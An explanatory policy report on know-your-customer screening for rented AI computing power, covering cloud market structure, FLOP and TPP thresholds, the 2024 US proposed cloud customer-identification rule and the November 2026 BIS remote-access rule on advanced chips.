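# Know-your-customer rules for rented AI computing power: which providers they reach and which they miss

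## Who rents out AI computing power, and what is customer screening?

Customer screening, or know-your-customer (KYC), is a seller's duty to establish who its customer is, who owns the customer and whether the law allows the sale. The best-known KYC rules apply to banks. Governments and researchers have proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), because a buyer who cannot legally obtain advanced AI chips, or who wants to hide a large project, can rent the same chips by the hour over the internet.

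The most advanced AI models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Few developers can afford their own, so most rent computing power through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage or networking and run their own choice of software on it. Regulators could use the company that owns the machines as a checkpoint between them and developers. How useful this would be depends on how much the company can see of its customers' work and how many other providers a rejected customer could try.

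### What the customer rents and what the seller can see

Providers offer AI computing power in roughly four forms. With "bare metal", the customer gets a whole server and installs all the software on it. A virtual machine runs on top of the provider's own software, which divides physical servers into separate rentable units. A managed cluster is a large group of linked servers on which the provider's software schedules the customer's jobs. With a model interface, the customer sends requests to a trained model and receives its output, but has no control of the machine.

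| What the customer rents | Who controls the software | What the seller can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Bare machine | The customer, down to the operating system | Customer and billing records, power draw, network traffic; activity inside the chips only with difficulty |
| Virtual machine | The customer, above the provider's own layer | The same, and often how busy the chips and their memory are |
| Managed cluster | The customer writes the jobs, the provider schedules them | The same, and how many chips each job occupies and for how long |
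| Model interface | The provider | Requests and answers, which pass through the provider's own software |

Much of what outsiders know about the first three rows comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews with six commercial ones between October 2023 and February 2024. The paper found that providers already hold names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, though a determined customer can fake much of this. Providers also have to know which hardware a customer reserved and for how many hours, and the customer can hardly alter that record. Engineers also routinely measure power draw and traffic between servers to keep a cluster healthy. A customer could disguise these patterns, though doing so would probably slow the work. Cloud services are designed so that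 the provider doesn't see the code, the training data or the model itself.

A provider can use such records to make a fair guess at what a customer is doing. A request for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast internal network suggests large-scale training, and steady use of the chips over weeks makes this more likely. Heim and colleagues cite a test on a public dataset of more than 3,000 GPU jobs, in which trained classifiers told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubt that classifiers would do as well on a commercial cloud. The researchers behind such tests mostly ran the jobs themselves on a narrow range of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide what they were running. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if each false alarm is reported to a regulator.

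When a provider rents out bare machines, it still controls the network but has difficulty measuring how hard the chips are working and at what numerical precision. Many of the newer AI clouds built their business on bare machines, according to a McKinsey analysis in @IT's *AWSの支配が揺らぎ、“新興勢”が躍進* (2026). A fast-growing part of the market therefore relies on the product that providers can monitor least. Providers can still use billing records to calculate the most computing a customer could have done on its rented chips, which is an upper limit on the size of any single job run on them.

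### The sellers

Hyperscalers are the very large general-purpose cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They sell all four products in the table, along with databases, storage and office software that have little to do with AI. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda are prominent examples, and Crusoe and Nscale are less prominent but have grown quickly.

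A GPU marketplace, such as Vast.ai or Akash Network, matches renters with chips that belong to many separate hosts, and owns few or none itself. A host may be a professional data centre or a person with a handful of machines. Information that a hyperscaler holds by itself can therefore be split between the platform, which has the account and payment details, and the host, which has the hardware.

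Resellers hold an account with a cloud provider and sell the capacity to others. They are hard to study because they rarely publicise their customers. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a vendor's blog post and therefore weak evidence, describes two Chinese cases. Shenzhen University spent about 200,000 yuan (some $28,000) through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, on AWS servers with Nvidia chips that US rules barred from export to China. Sichuan University planned to buy access to OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure from Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology. The sums are small, but the cases illustrate that the holder of a cloud account can be someone other than the user.

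Foreign (non-US) clouds include Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei in China, and companies in allied countries, such as Nscale in Britain. Inference providers run trained models for customers and usually sell them the output without giving them control of the machine. Together AI and Fireworks AI work this way, as do OpenAI and Anthropic when they sell access to their own models.

One company can belong to several of these groups. Nebius, for example, is a neocloud officially based in the Netherlands, and it also runs an inference platform called Token Factory. A duty that applies to one type of company will therefore cover some of Nebius's sales and perhaps miss others, so it is safer to look at what the customer received in each sale and who provided it.

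### How fragmented is the market?

It is fair to call the market fragmented, judging by the number of companies in it. The market research firm Synergy Research Group found nine neoclouds among the 40 largest cloud providers in the second quarter of 2026, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). That ranking leaves out smaller sellers, which would include most marketplace hosts, so the total number of companies renting out AI chips is larger by an unknown amount.

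Spending is far more concentrated. Synergy put worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 per cent in a year. AWS took 26 per cent of it, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, as TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reported. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists the next largest as Oracle and Alibaba at 4 per cent each, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) at 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2 each. Those eight companies account for about three quarters of the market. A dozen others, including Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and IBM, each hold about 1 per cent.

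The newcomers have so far reduced this concentration only slightly. The three hyperscalers' share was 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 a year later and 63 in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). In 2026 it was back at 61. Omdia, another research firm, put their share at 66 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*. The two firms probably define the market differently.

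US companies also have a large share of the market outside the United States. The country made up 44 per cent of the global market in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). Since the three hyperscalers took 61 per cent, at least 17 percentage points of their share must have come from other countries.

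All these shares describe cloud spending in general, which is an imperfect stand-in for AI chips. Synergy attributes about a third of the market to AI services. Its chief analyst put the neoclouds' share at 5 per cent of the whole market in early 2026 and considerably higher in the AI segments, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Річний обсяг продажу світового хмарного ринку перевищив пів трильйона доларів* (2026). A separate Synergy estimate, reported in ServerNews' *Объём мирового рынка неооблаков достигнет $400 млрд к 2031 году*, gives them revenue of $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and more than $25 billion over that year. That $9 billion would be nearly 8 per cent of the quarter's $119 billion total, so the two estimates evidently count different things. If nearly all neocloud revenue comes from AI, either estimate implies that neoclouds receive roughly a fifth of AI cloud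 spending. This is rough arithmetic across different quarters, but it shows why rules that covered only hyperscalers would miss a substantial part of the market.

Revenue within the neocloud sector is concentrated in its largest companies. CoreWeave's revenue passed $1.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, which was about a sixth of Synergy's neocloud total. For the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion and contracted future revenue of $132.5 billion. It also reported more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power, double the amount at the start of the year. Nebius (2026) reported revenue of $980.8 million for the same quarter. About $325 million of that was non-recurring revenue from partners who pay for the chips while Nebius supplies the design and the platform, according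 to Zacks Equity Research's *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026). Nebius may catch up. It has contracts for 4 gigawatts of power, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026), compared with CoreWeave's 4.6, though a company can have a power contract long before it has a working data centre. AWS had revenue of $46 billion in the same quarter, more than twelve times CoreWeave's.

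Much of the neoclouds' capacity goes to the same large companies that screening proposals already considered. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a deal with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion, total commitments from OpenAI of up to $22.4 billion, and a sixth contract with an unnamed hyperscaler. Its contracted future revenue was then $55.6 billion. Meta and OpenAI could account for as much as two thirds of that, although both deal figures are maximums and CoreWeave may already have recorded some of OpenAI's commitment as revenue. Nebius signed a five-year contract with Meta for about $3 billion and a far larger one with Microsoft, according to Techzine's *Nebius hits 355 percent growth and signs AI deal with Meta*. More recently, it added Databricks and Snowflake, which also sell cloud services.

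Under these contracts, the neoclouds' biggest customers are well-known companies that are easy to identify. But when a hyperscaler rents machines from a neocloud and lets its own customers use them, the neocloud's customer records list only the hyperscaler, and only the hyperscaler knows who is using the machines. Revenue figures can also count the same chips twice, because they can appear in both the neocloud's sales and the hyperscaler's.

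Rising prices suggest that computing power is scarce. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25 per cent in July 2026 and by another 10 per cent later in the quarter, a combined increase of 37.5 per cent, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). The company told analysts that rents for chips of Nvidia's older Ampere and Hopper generations rose by 30 to 50 per cent in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Nebius's average hourly price for one GPU rose by more than 20 per cent. These percentages don't show what a given buyer pays per hour.

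A provider with more customers than it can serve loses little by turning a doubtful one away, so screening should lose it less business now than it would in a glut. Prepaid, negotiated contracts also help, because a customer who signs one leaves a much clearer record than one who opens an account with a credit card. Contracts that included prepayment made up more than 90 per cent of the contract value Nebius signed in the third quarter of 2026. Neither point applies strongly to small rentals on a marketplace.

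### Screening on the model of the banks

International standards against money laundering and terrorist financing require a bank to identify each customer by collecting a name, an address and an official number, then to verify those details against documents or independent sources. If the customer is a company, the bank looks for the beneficial owner, the person or entity that ultimately owns or controls it. The bank keeps records of all this so that investigators can reconstruct events, and it reports suspicious dealings to the authorities. Riskier customers get "enhanced due diligence", which can go as far as a commissioned intelligence report on the owner.

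The same steps apply to computing power with little change. Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a neocloud for 2,000 GPUs. The neocloud would record the company's details, check them against the Singapore register, trace the shareholders and perhaps find a parent company in Shenzhen. It would then have to decide whether the law allowed the sale. If the customer then trained a very large model, a reporting duty could require the neocloud to tell the government.

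The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, announced a proposed rule on cloud customers in a press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). BIS worried that foreign hackers could use US clouds to attack US infrastructure, and that malicious actors could train large AI models on them. The first concern had already led to an executive order in January 2021 that told the Commerce Department to propose customer identification rules for clouds. An order in October 2023 added the training of large models by foreign customers.

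Export control is another reason to screen customers. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a user in Beijing can remotely use a chip in a Malaysian data centre. BIS addressed this in a November 2026 interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises. Heim and colleagues add a reason that has little to do with foreign customers. If an AI system causes serious harm, the cloud provider's records would help investigators find out who built it, and a provider can cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

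The comparison with banking has limits. A bank can see the payments that the law regulates, whereas a cloud provider can see that its chips are in use but has to infer what they are being used for. Banks also work under standards that the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, promotes in most of the world. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar body for computing power, and warn that one country acting alone could push customers, and eventually providers, towards places with laxer rules. Both industries have to deal with false documents, and AI-generated identity documents are making the problem worse.

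Bank-style checks also cannot cover a developer that owns its data centres, because it has no outside seller to screen it. Heim and colleagues want any oversight scheme to include such companies, but they concede that a provider and a developer in the same company have reason to collude. For that case, they suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspection by the regulator.

### Measuring computing power: FLOP and TPP

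Rules of this kind need a threshold to separate ordinary customers from those who deserve attention, and regulators have used two units to set it. The first is FLOP, which measures the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, typically additions or multiplications of two numbers. The second is total processing performance (TPP), which measures how fast a chip is, regardless of how it is used.

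Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP over a full day. Training runs fall well short of that peak. At an assumed 40 per cent of it, one chip delivers about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the October 2023 executive order, would then need about 32,500 H100s for 90 days.

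A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For the H100, 989 times 16 gives about 15,800. The same chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 times 8 gives 15,832, the usual figure. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. TPP excludes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the correct formula but halves the H100's score because it mistakes 989 for the speed with sparsity.

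US export rules cover chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also meet a further condition, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the higher threshold and 9.9 times the lower one, so the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, must mean the lower one when it puts the chip at almost ten times the threshold.

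The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their scores. The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12,000,000, which 758 H100s would cross. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750. At the same assumed 40 per cent of peak speed, the 758 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

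The two thresholds cover very different sets of customers. Only a handful of companies in the world can attempt a run of 10^26 FLOP, and Heim and colleagues rest much of their case on this, arguing that thorough checks are affordable because so few customers need them. Many more companies could rent a cluster of 758 H100s, so a provider applying that threshold would have to check the ownership of many more customers. The provider can calculate aggregate TPP from the number and type of chips in the contract, before the customer has run anything. FLOP depends on what the customer does afterwards, and to judge that the provider has only the upper limit from its billing records and whatever it can infer from how the machines behave.

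## What would the 2024 US proposed rule have required, and what became of it?

The proposed rule of January 2024 would have required US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and notify the government when such a customer trained a very large AI model. The latest records of its status still list it as a proposal, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. Its wording is still useful for seeing which sellers and customers such a rule can reach.

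### The two orders behind the proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It called for customer identification rules and allowed the Secretary of Commerce to restrict accounts linked to cyberattacks. Hackers were renting US servers, using them briefly and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain any records. If they rented through a foreign reseller, there might be no record of them. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. President Obama had declared the emergency in April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad.

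The Department of Commerce first asked for public comment in September 2021, in an advance notice titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), and received 21 comments. It had still not published a proposal when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023. Besides the reports on large training runs, that order called for US providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers too.

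The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), proposed on 29 January 2024, covered both orders. It has a long preamble explaining the department's choices and eleven sections of regulatory text. The two conflict in several places, and only the regulatory text would have become law.

### Which companies and products the definitions covered

The Department of Commerce counted a service as an IaaS product only if the customer could run "software that is not predefined" on it, including operating systems and applications. The definition included free trials, virtual machines, whole bare-metal servers, and managed services in which the provider handles part of the configuration.

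In the preamble, the department said the definition would also cover content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services, and the systems that translate domain names into internet addresses, but not domain name registration. Customers often don't run their own software on the covered services, so it is hard to see how all of these services would meet the test in the regulatory text.

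Almost every duty applied only to sellers that met two definitions: they had to be US IaaS providers, and they had to offer US IaaS products. A US IaaS provider is any US person that offers any IaaS product. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, together with their foreign branches. A US IaaS product is one that is owned by a US person or operated on US territory. A Delaware company renting out servers in Frankfurt through a branch would have had to comply, but a German subsidiary doing the same would not have counted as a US provider. Several commenters had asked for this exclusion in 2021, and the department agreed.

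The proposed rule would have applied to providers of any size. The department considered exempting small firms but decided against it, reasoning that attackers could do damage through a small provider too. US resellers would also have counted as providers, although a company that only resold could have adopted the screening procedure of the provider it bought from.

A foreign reseller is any reseller that is not a US person. The intermediary that obtained AWS servers for Shenzhen University would probably have been one, if its account was with the US company itself. The department planned to regulate foreign resellers through their US providers, so each duty on a reseller was in practice a duty on its provider to make it comply.

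### Identifying and verifying customers

The rule would have required each provider to write a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a screening procedure suited to its size, products and risks. The provider would first have had to establish whether each potential customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they all were, the rest of the rule would not have applied to the account. The proposed text let providers decide what to ask at this stage, but required "reasonable due diligence" when someone claimed to be a US person.

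Before opening an account, providers would have had to collect the name, address, email address and telephone number of each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner, along with the means and source of payment and the place from which they would use the service. Providers would also have had to record the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access, for as long as the account existed. In the preamble, the Department of Commerce described a broader duty to collect the basic data from all customers, American or not. Commenters had told the department that providers collected no uniform set of data and normally asked only for an email address and a payment method.

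The provider would then have had to verify the foreign customer's identity through documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The department did not ask for national identification numbers, which banks normally collect, because it had concluded from public comments that checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. The provider's CIP would also have had to specify when, if verification failed, to refuse the account, allow restricted or closely monitored use in the meantime, or close the account.

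The proposed rule defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owned or controlled at least 25 per cent of the customer, or who exercised "substantial control" over it. If five people held equal shares in a customer, none of them would have met the ownership test, and the provider would have had to look for someone with substantial control. The department did not define that term and asked the public to comment on it.

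Because the definition covered only individuals, a parent company could never be a beneficial owner. Suppose a listed Chinese company with thousands of small shareholders had set up a subsidiary in Delaware. The subsidiary would have been a US person, and no individual would have owned a quarter of it. It could have passed as an American customer unless the provider found a foreign individual who controlled it, such as a dominant chairman. A Singapore subsidiary of the same company would have counted as a foreign customer. Even then, the provider could have sold to it after verifying its identity, because the rule did not treat foreign ownership as a reason to refuse.

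The proposal would have required providers to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, and to certify their CIP to the department every year. On the certification form, a provider would have reported how it verified identities and detected attacks, how many customers it had, who its foreign resellers were, and how many accounts belonged to foreign customers it had not verified. For each of those accounts, it would have had to explain what it would do and when it would shut off access. A new provider could not have opened an account for any foreign customer until it had filed the form. The department could have demanded a copy of any CIP within ten days, requested an audit and ordered the provider to fix defects, but it did not plan to approve each CIP in advance. It expected to give companies up to a year to comply after a final rule.

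### Screening by foreign resellers

The proposed rule would have let a US provider sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own written customer identification program (CIP) with the same checks and records. The provider would have had to collect these CIPs, file a yearly certification for each reseller and hand over copies on request.

The preamble and the regulatory text differ on how to handle a reseller that failed to comply. According to the preamble, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence of the failure. Under the regulatory text, the provider would first have had to "take steps" to close the account. The 30-day deadline would have applied once the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing the relationship otherwise increased the risk of attacks. A reseller that neglected its AI training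 reports would have received a notice and a request for written proof. If it still did not comply, the provider would have had to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances.

The provider would have needed information from the reseller to enforce any of this, because the reseller would have held the customer records. The Department of Commerce could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because US providers treat that information as confidential.

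### Exemptions, special measures and penalties

A provider could have won an exemption from the CIP duties by setting up an approved programme against abuse. It would have needed to define warning signs of an attack, monitor accounts for them, respond, and put a board or senior manager in charge. The Secretary of Commerce would have decided on each request after consulting the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence. Providers that helped police investigations or joined an industry consortium for sharing data on threats would have had a better chance of approval. The Secretary could have revoked an exemption at any time, and exempt providers would still have had to file the AI training report.

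Special measures were the proposed rule's main tool for keeping customers out. They would have let the Secretary ban or set conditions on accounts held by particular foreigners with a pattern of using US clouds for attacks or selling them to attackers. The Secretary could have done the same to everyone in a foreign country if a "significant number" of people there did either. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have had to weigh the harm to US providers' competitive position and to legitimate business.

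These measures would have been slow, which made them poorly suited to stopping hackers who, by the department's own account, quickly move from one server to the next. According to the preamble, the measures would have taken effect 30 days after publication. Under the regulatory text, they would have taken effect immediately, but providers would not have had to act on them for 180 days. Each measure would have expired after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, so without an extension it would have bound providers for only about six months.

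The penalties came from IEEPA. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a $10 million cluster rental, the maximum would have been $20 million. Wilful violations were crimes punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### The report on AI training

A US provider would have had to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that resulted or could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The provider would not have needed permission for the sale, and the customer could have continued training.

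The Department of Commerce did not include a numerical threshold in its definition of such a model, although Order 14110 contained an interim test based on FLOP. The department planned to publish the technical conditions separately, as interpretive rules, and update them as technology advanced. US agencies can normally issue interpretive rules without another round of public comment, so the department could have changed the threshold quickly, with less warning for providers.

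A provider would have had to report what it had "knowledge" of, a term the department borrowed from the export regulations. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate disregard of the facts, so a provider could not have protected itself by refusing to look. It is less clear how hard a provider would have had to look. The certification form would have required each provider to describe its tools for detecting large training runs, which suggests that the department expected providers to have some.

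Four examples in the regulatory text illustrate who would report:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the planned model meets the technical conditions. The provider reports it.
- A US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure. If it has reason to believe the foreign company will train such a model with them, the deal is reportable.
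- A US company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client, and then changes during training give it reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions. The deal becomes reportable at that point.
- A US company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a building that belongs to a third company. The company doing the training reports, and the owner of the building does not.

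In every example, the provider knows the model's specifications or has some other reason to expect a large model. None involves a customer who rents a large cluster without explaining its plans. The phrase "could result" might cover that customer, since billing records would show that the rented chips could train a large model. But a provider could reply that it didn't know of any training, and the text doesn't settle whether the rule would still apply.

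The provider would have had to file a report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. Because the definition of a transaction included proposed deals, a report could have arrived before training began. A foreign reseller would have had the same 15 days to report to its US provider, which then had to file with the department within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines could conflict. A reseller that learned of a training run 40 days after the transaction could have reported on time as late as day 55, when its provider was already 25 days late.

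The report would have had to identify the customer and its ultimate owner, and include the payment details and internet addresses from the CIP. It would also have had to give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of AI chip, and the arrangements for protecting the finished model against theft. Finally, it would have listed any security incident in the previous four years that had exposed a model. A cloud provider would know the chip type and could estimate the operations, but only the customer would know most of the rest. The department estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which looks optimistic.

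### How many firms, and at what cost?

The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. For the lower figure, it counted a "core group" of IaaS providers operating in the United States and assumed that they had no domestic resellers. For the upper figure, it added the 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau had counted as telecommunications resellers in 2020. It acknowledged that most of these firms probably didn't resell IaaS products, but it had no data on how many did.

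Judging by the lower figure, the department seems to have had in mind a market of a few established companies selling straight to their customers. It also wrote that four large providers dominated the market, but it named neither the four nor the 25. If the four are among the 25, the other 21 were smaller companies, and some may have been neoclouds, so the figure doesn't show that the department overlooked them. The rule would have covered any company that met its definition of a US provider, whether or not the department had counted it. The upper figure is even less informative about AI computing, because a GPU cloud that owns its machines is not a telecommunications reseller.

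The cost estimates for US firms depend heavily on these counts. The totals below are annual, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a 7 per cent discount rate.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing a CIP | $25,122 | $2.3 million |
| Checking new accounts | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
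| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2.9 million |
| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Total | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

Averaged over all the firms in each count, this is about $11,000 to $93,000 per firm. The low total is not believable, because it assumes that 20 of the 25 core providers would each check 100 new accounts a year, or 2,000 for the whole group, which includes the world's largest cloud providers. The high estimate assumes 1,000 accounts per firm. At the department's rate of 20 minutes and $39 per account, a provider with a million new foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million on checks.

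The estimates also leave out some costs. They cover only checks on new accounts, although providers would have had to deal with existing foreign customers whose identity they had not verified. They exclude foreign resellers' expenses because those would fall on foreign companies. The department put the cost to the government at $409,200, but the figures it multiplied (500 notifications, two officials, ten hours each, $102.30 an hour) come to $1,023,000. It gave no figure for the benefits, saying it lacked the data.

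Reporting on AI training alone would have been a much smaller burden than these totals suggest, because so few customers can attempt a run large enough to report. Nearly all the cost would have come from the checks on ordinary foreign accounts, which Order 13984 required because of hacking.

### Objections and replies

In the 2024 preamble, the Department of Commerce responded to objections that commenters had raised in 2021. Some commenters had argued that identity checks would fail because serious attackers know how to get around them, which the department recorded but did not answer directly. This objection is strongest for small accounts, which a hacker can open with a stolen identity and abandon within days. Someone planning a very large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, usually under a negotiated contract, and would find it harder to keep up a false identity for that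 long.

Most commenters expected the rule to be costly. In response, the department let each provider design its own CIP, allowed resellers to use another provider's, and offered exemptions. Others worried that the rule would conflict with European and Californian privacy law. The department replied that these laws either did not protect the data it wanted or had exceptions that covered it, but it did not specify which exceptions. That answer lacks detail, given that the rule would have required US companies to log every access by their foreign customers.

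Some commenters warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to clouds based outside the United States. In response, the department pointed to the requirement to consider competitive harm before choosing a measure. That requirement would have helped with individual bans, but it would not have kept customers who preferred a provider that asked fewer questions.

The comment period on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024 (Akin Gump, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition of an IaaS product was vague enough to cover virtually any online service that lets users enter information. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presented the proposal as consistent with the industry's own understanding of these products.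 i2Coalition's claim goes too far as a reading of the regulatory text, since filling in a web form is not running one's own software. The complaint is stronger against the preamble, where the department stretched the definition to services on which many customers run no software of their own.

Critics also questioned the evidence for the rule. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, pointed out that there was still little public information about the threat nearly a decade into the national emergency, and doubted that the cost was justified on that basis. i2Coalition likewise found no substantial support for the claim that the rule would work. The department had partly conceded the point by admitting that it could not calculate the number of attacks or put a value on preventing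 them. The objection is less damaging to the AI training report, which was meant to collect information the government did not have. Even so, the department offered no evidence of a foreign customer training a dangerous model on a US cloud.

### What became of the proposal?

In the White House notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated 24 March 2026, President Trump extended the 2015 emergency for another year from 1 April 2026. The notice lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency, with no sign that it has been revoked, and lists Order 14110 as revoked by Executive Order 14148 of 20 January 2025. So as of March 2026, the order behind the customer checks was still in force, but the order behind the AI training report and the screening by foreign resellers was not.

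The effect of this on those two parts of the proposal is less certain. The Department of Commerce cited IEEPA, Order 13984 and an older order on technology supply chains as its authority at the start of the regulatory text, and left out Order 14110. Order 13984 also mentions verifying foreign "sub-lessees", which might support some screening of resellers' customers. The department could try to argue from these points that it can still require both the AI training report and the reseller duties. But it had traced both to Order 14110 in the preamble, so it would need a new justification for them.

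None of these official documents shows whether the department has finalised the proposal, withdrawn it or left it open. The White House notice doesn't mention it. The government's catalogue entry for the 2024 publication, Department of Commerce (2024), classes it as a proposed rule with comments due by 29 April 2024 and gives no later history. AGORA, an unofficial database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, but AGORA collected its copy of the text in March 2025, so the entry may be out of date.

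Under Order 13984, as the department quotes it, the Secretary "shall propose for notice and comment regulations", and the department did that in January 2024. The order does not obviously require the department to issue a final rule. A proposed rule is not binding, so unless the department has since issued a final version, US cloud providers have no duty under this text to verify a foreign customer or report a training run.

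## What does the US remote-access rule of November 2026 require?

Before November 2026, Chinese companies needed a licence to buy the most advanced US AI chips, but they seemed able to rent them in other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity doesn't ship any goods, software or technology to the user. The sale therefore fell outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces.

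The remote-access rule closed part of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the data centre gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule is law. BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, but BIS may still revise it after public comment. The 60-day comment period ends on 18 January 2027, a federal holiday, which is probably why National Law Review gives the deadline as 19 January.

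### How rented chips escaped the controls

From 17 November 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the chips were for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which BIS lists as Country Group D:5, include China, Russia and Iran. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the aim was to stop companies covered by the rule from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

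A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not buy the chips without a licence. It was less clear whether an independent Malaysian data centre could buy them and rent them to the same subsidiary. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" in the restricted group but did not expressly mention renting (National Law Review, 2026).

The Biden administration dealt with renting more directly in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025). The rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions for favoured countries and small orders. For certain purchases, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips outside a list of 18 countries. According to a summary on JD Supra, the promise also covered renting them out as IaaS. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule,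 but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

At the same time, BIS warned suppliers of chips or services about companies that rent out computing power (IaaS companies). If an IaaS company trained AI models for a company based in an arms-embargoed country, BIS would treat supplying it as a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model suited to such uses could be added to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the parties named on it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning was not a general ban on renting chips to Chinese companies for commercial work.

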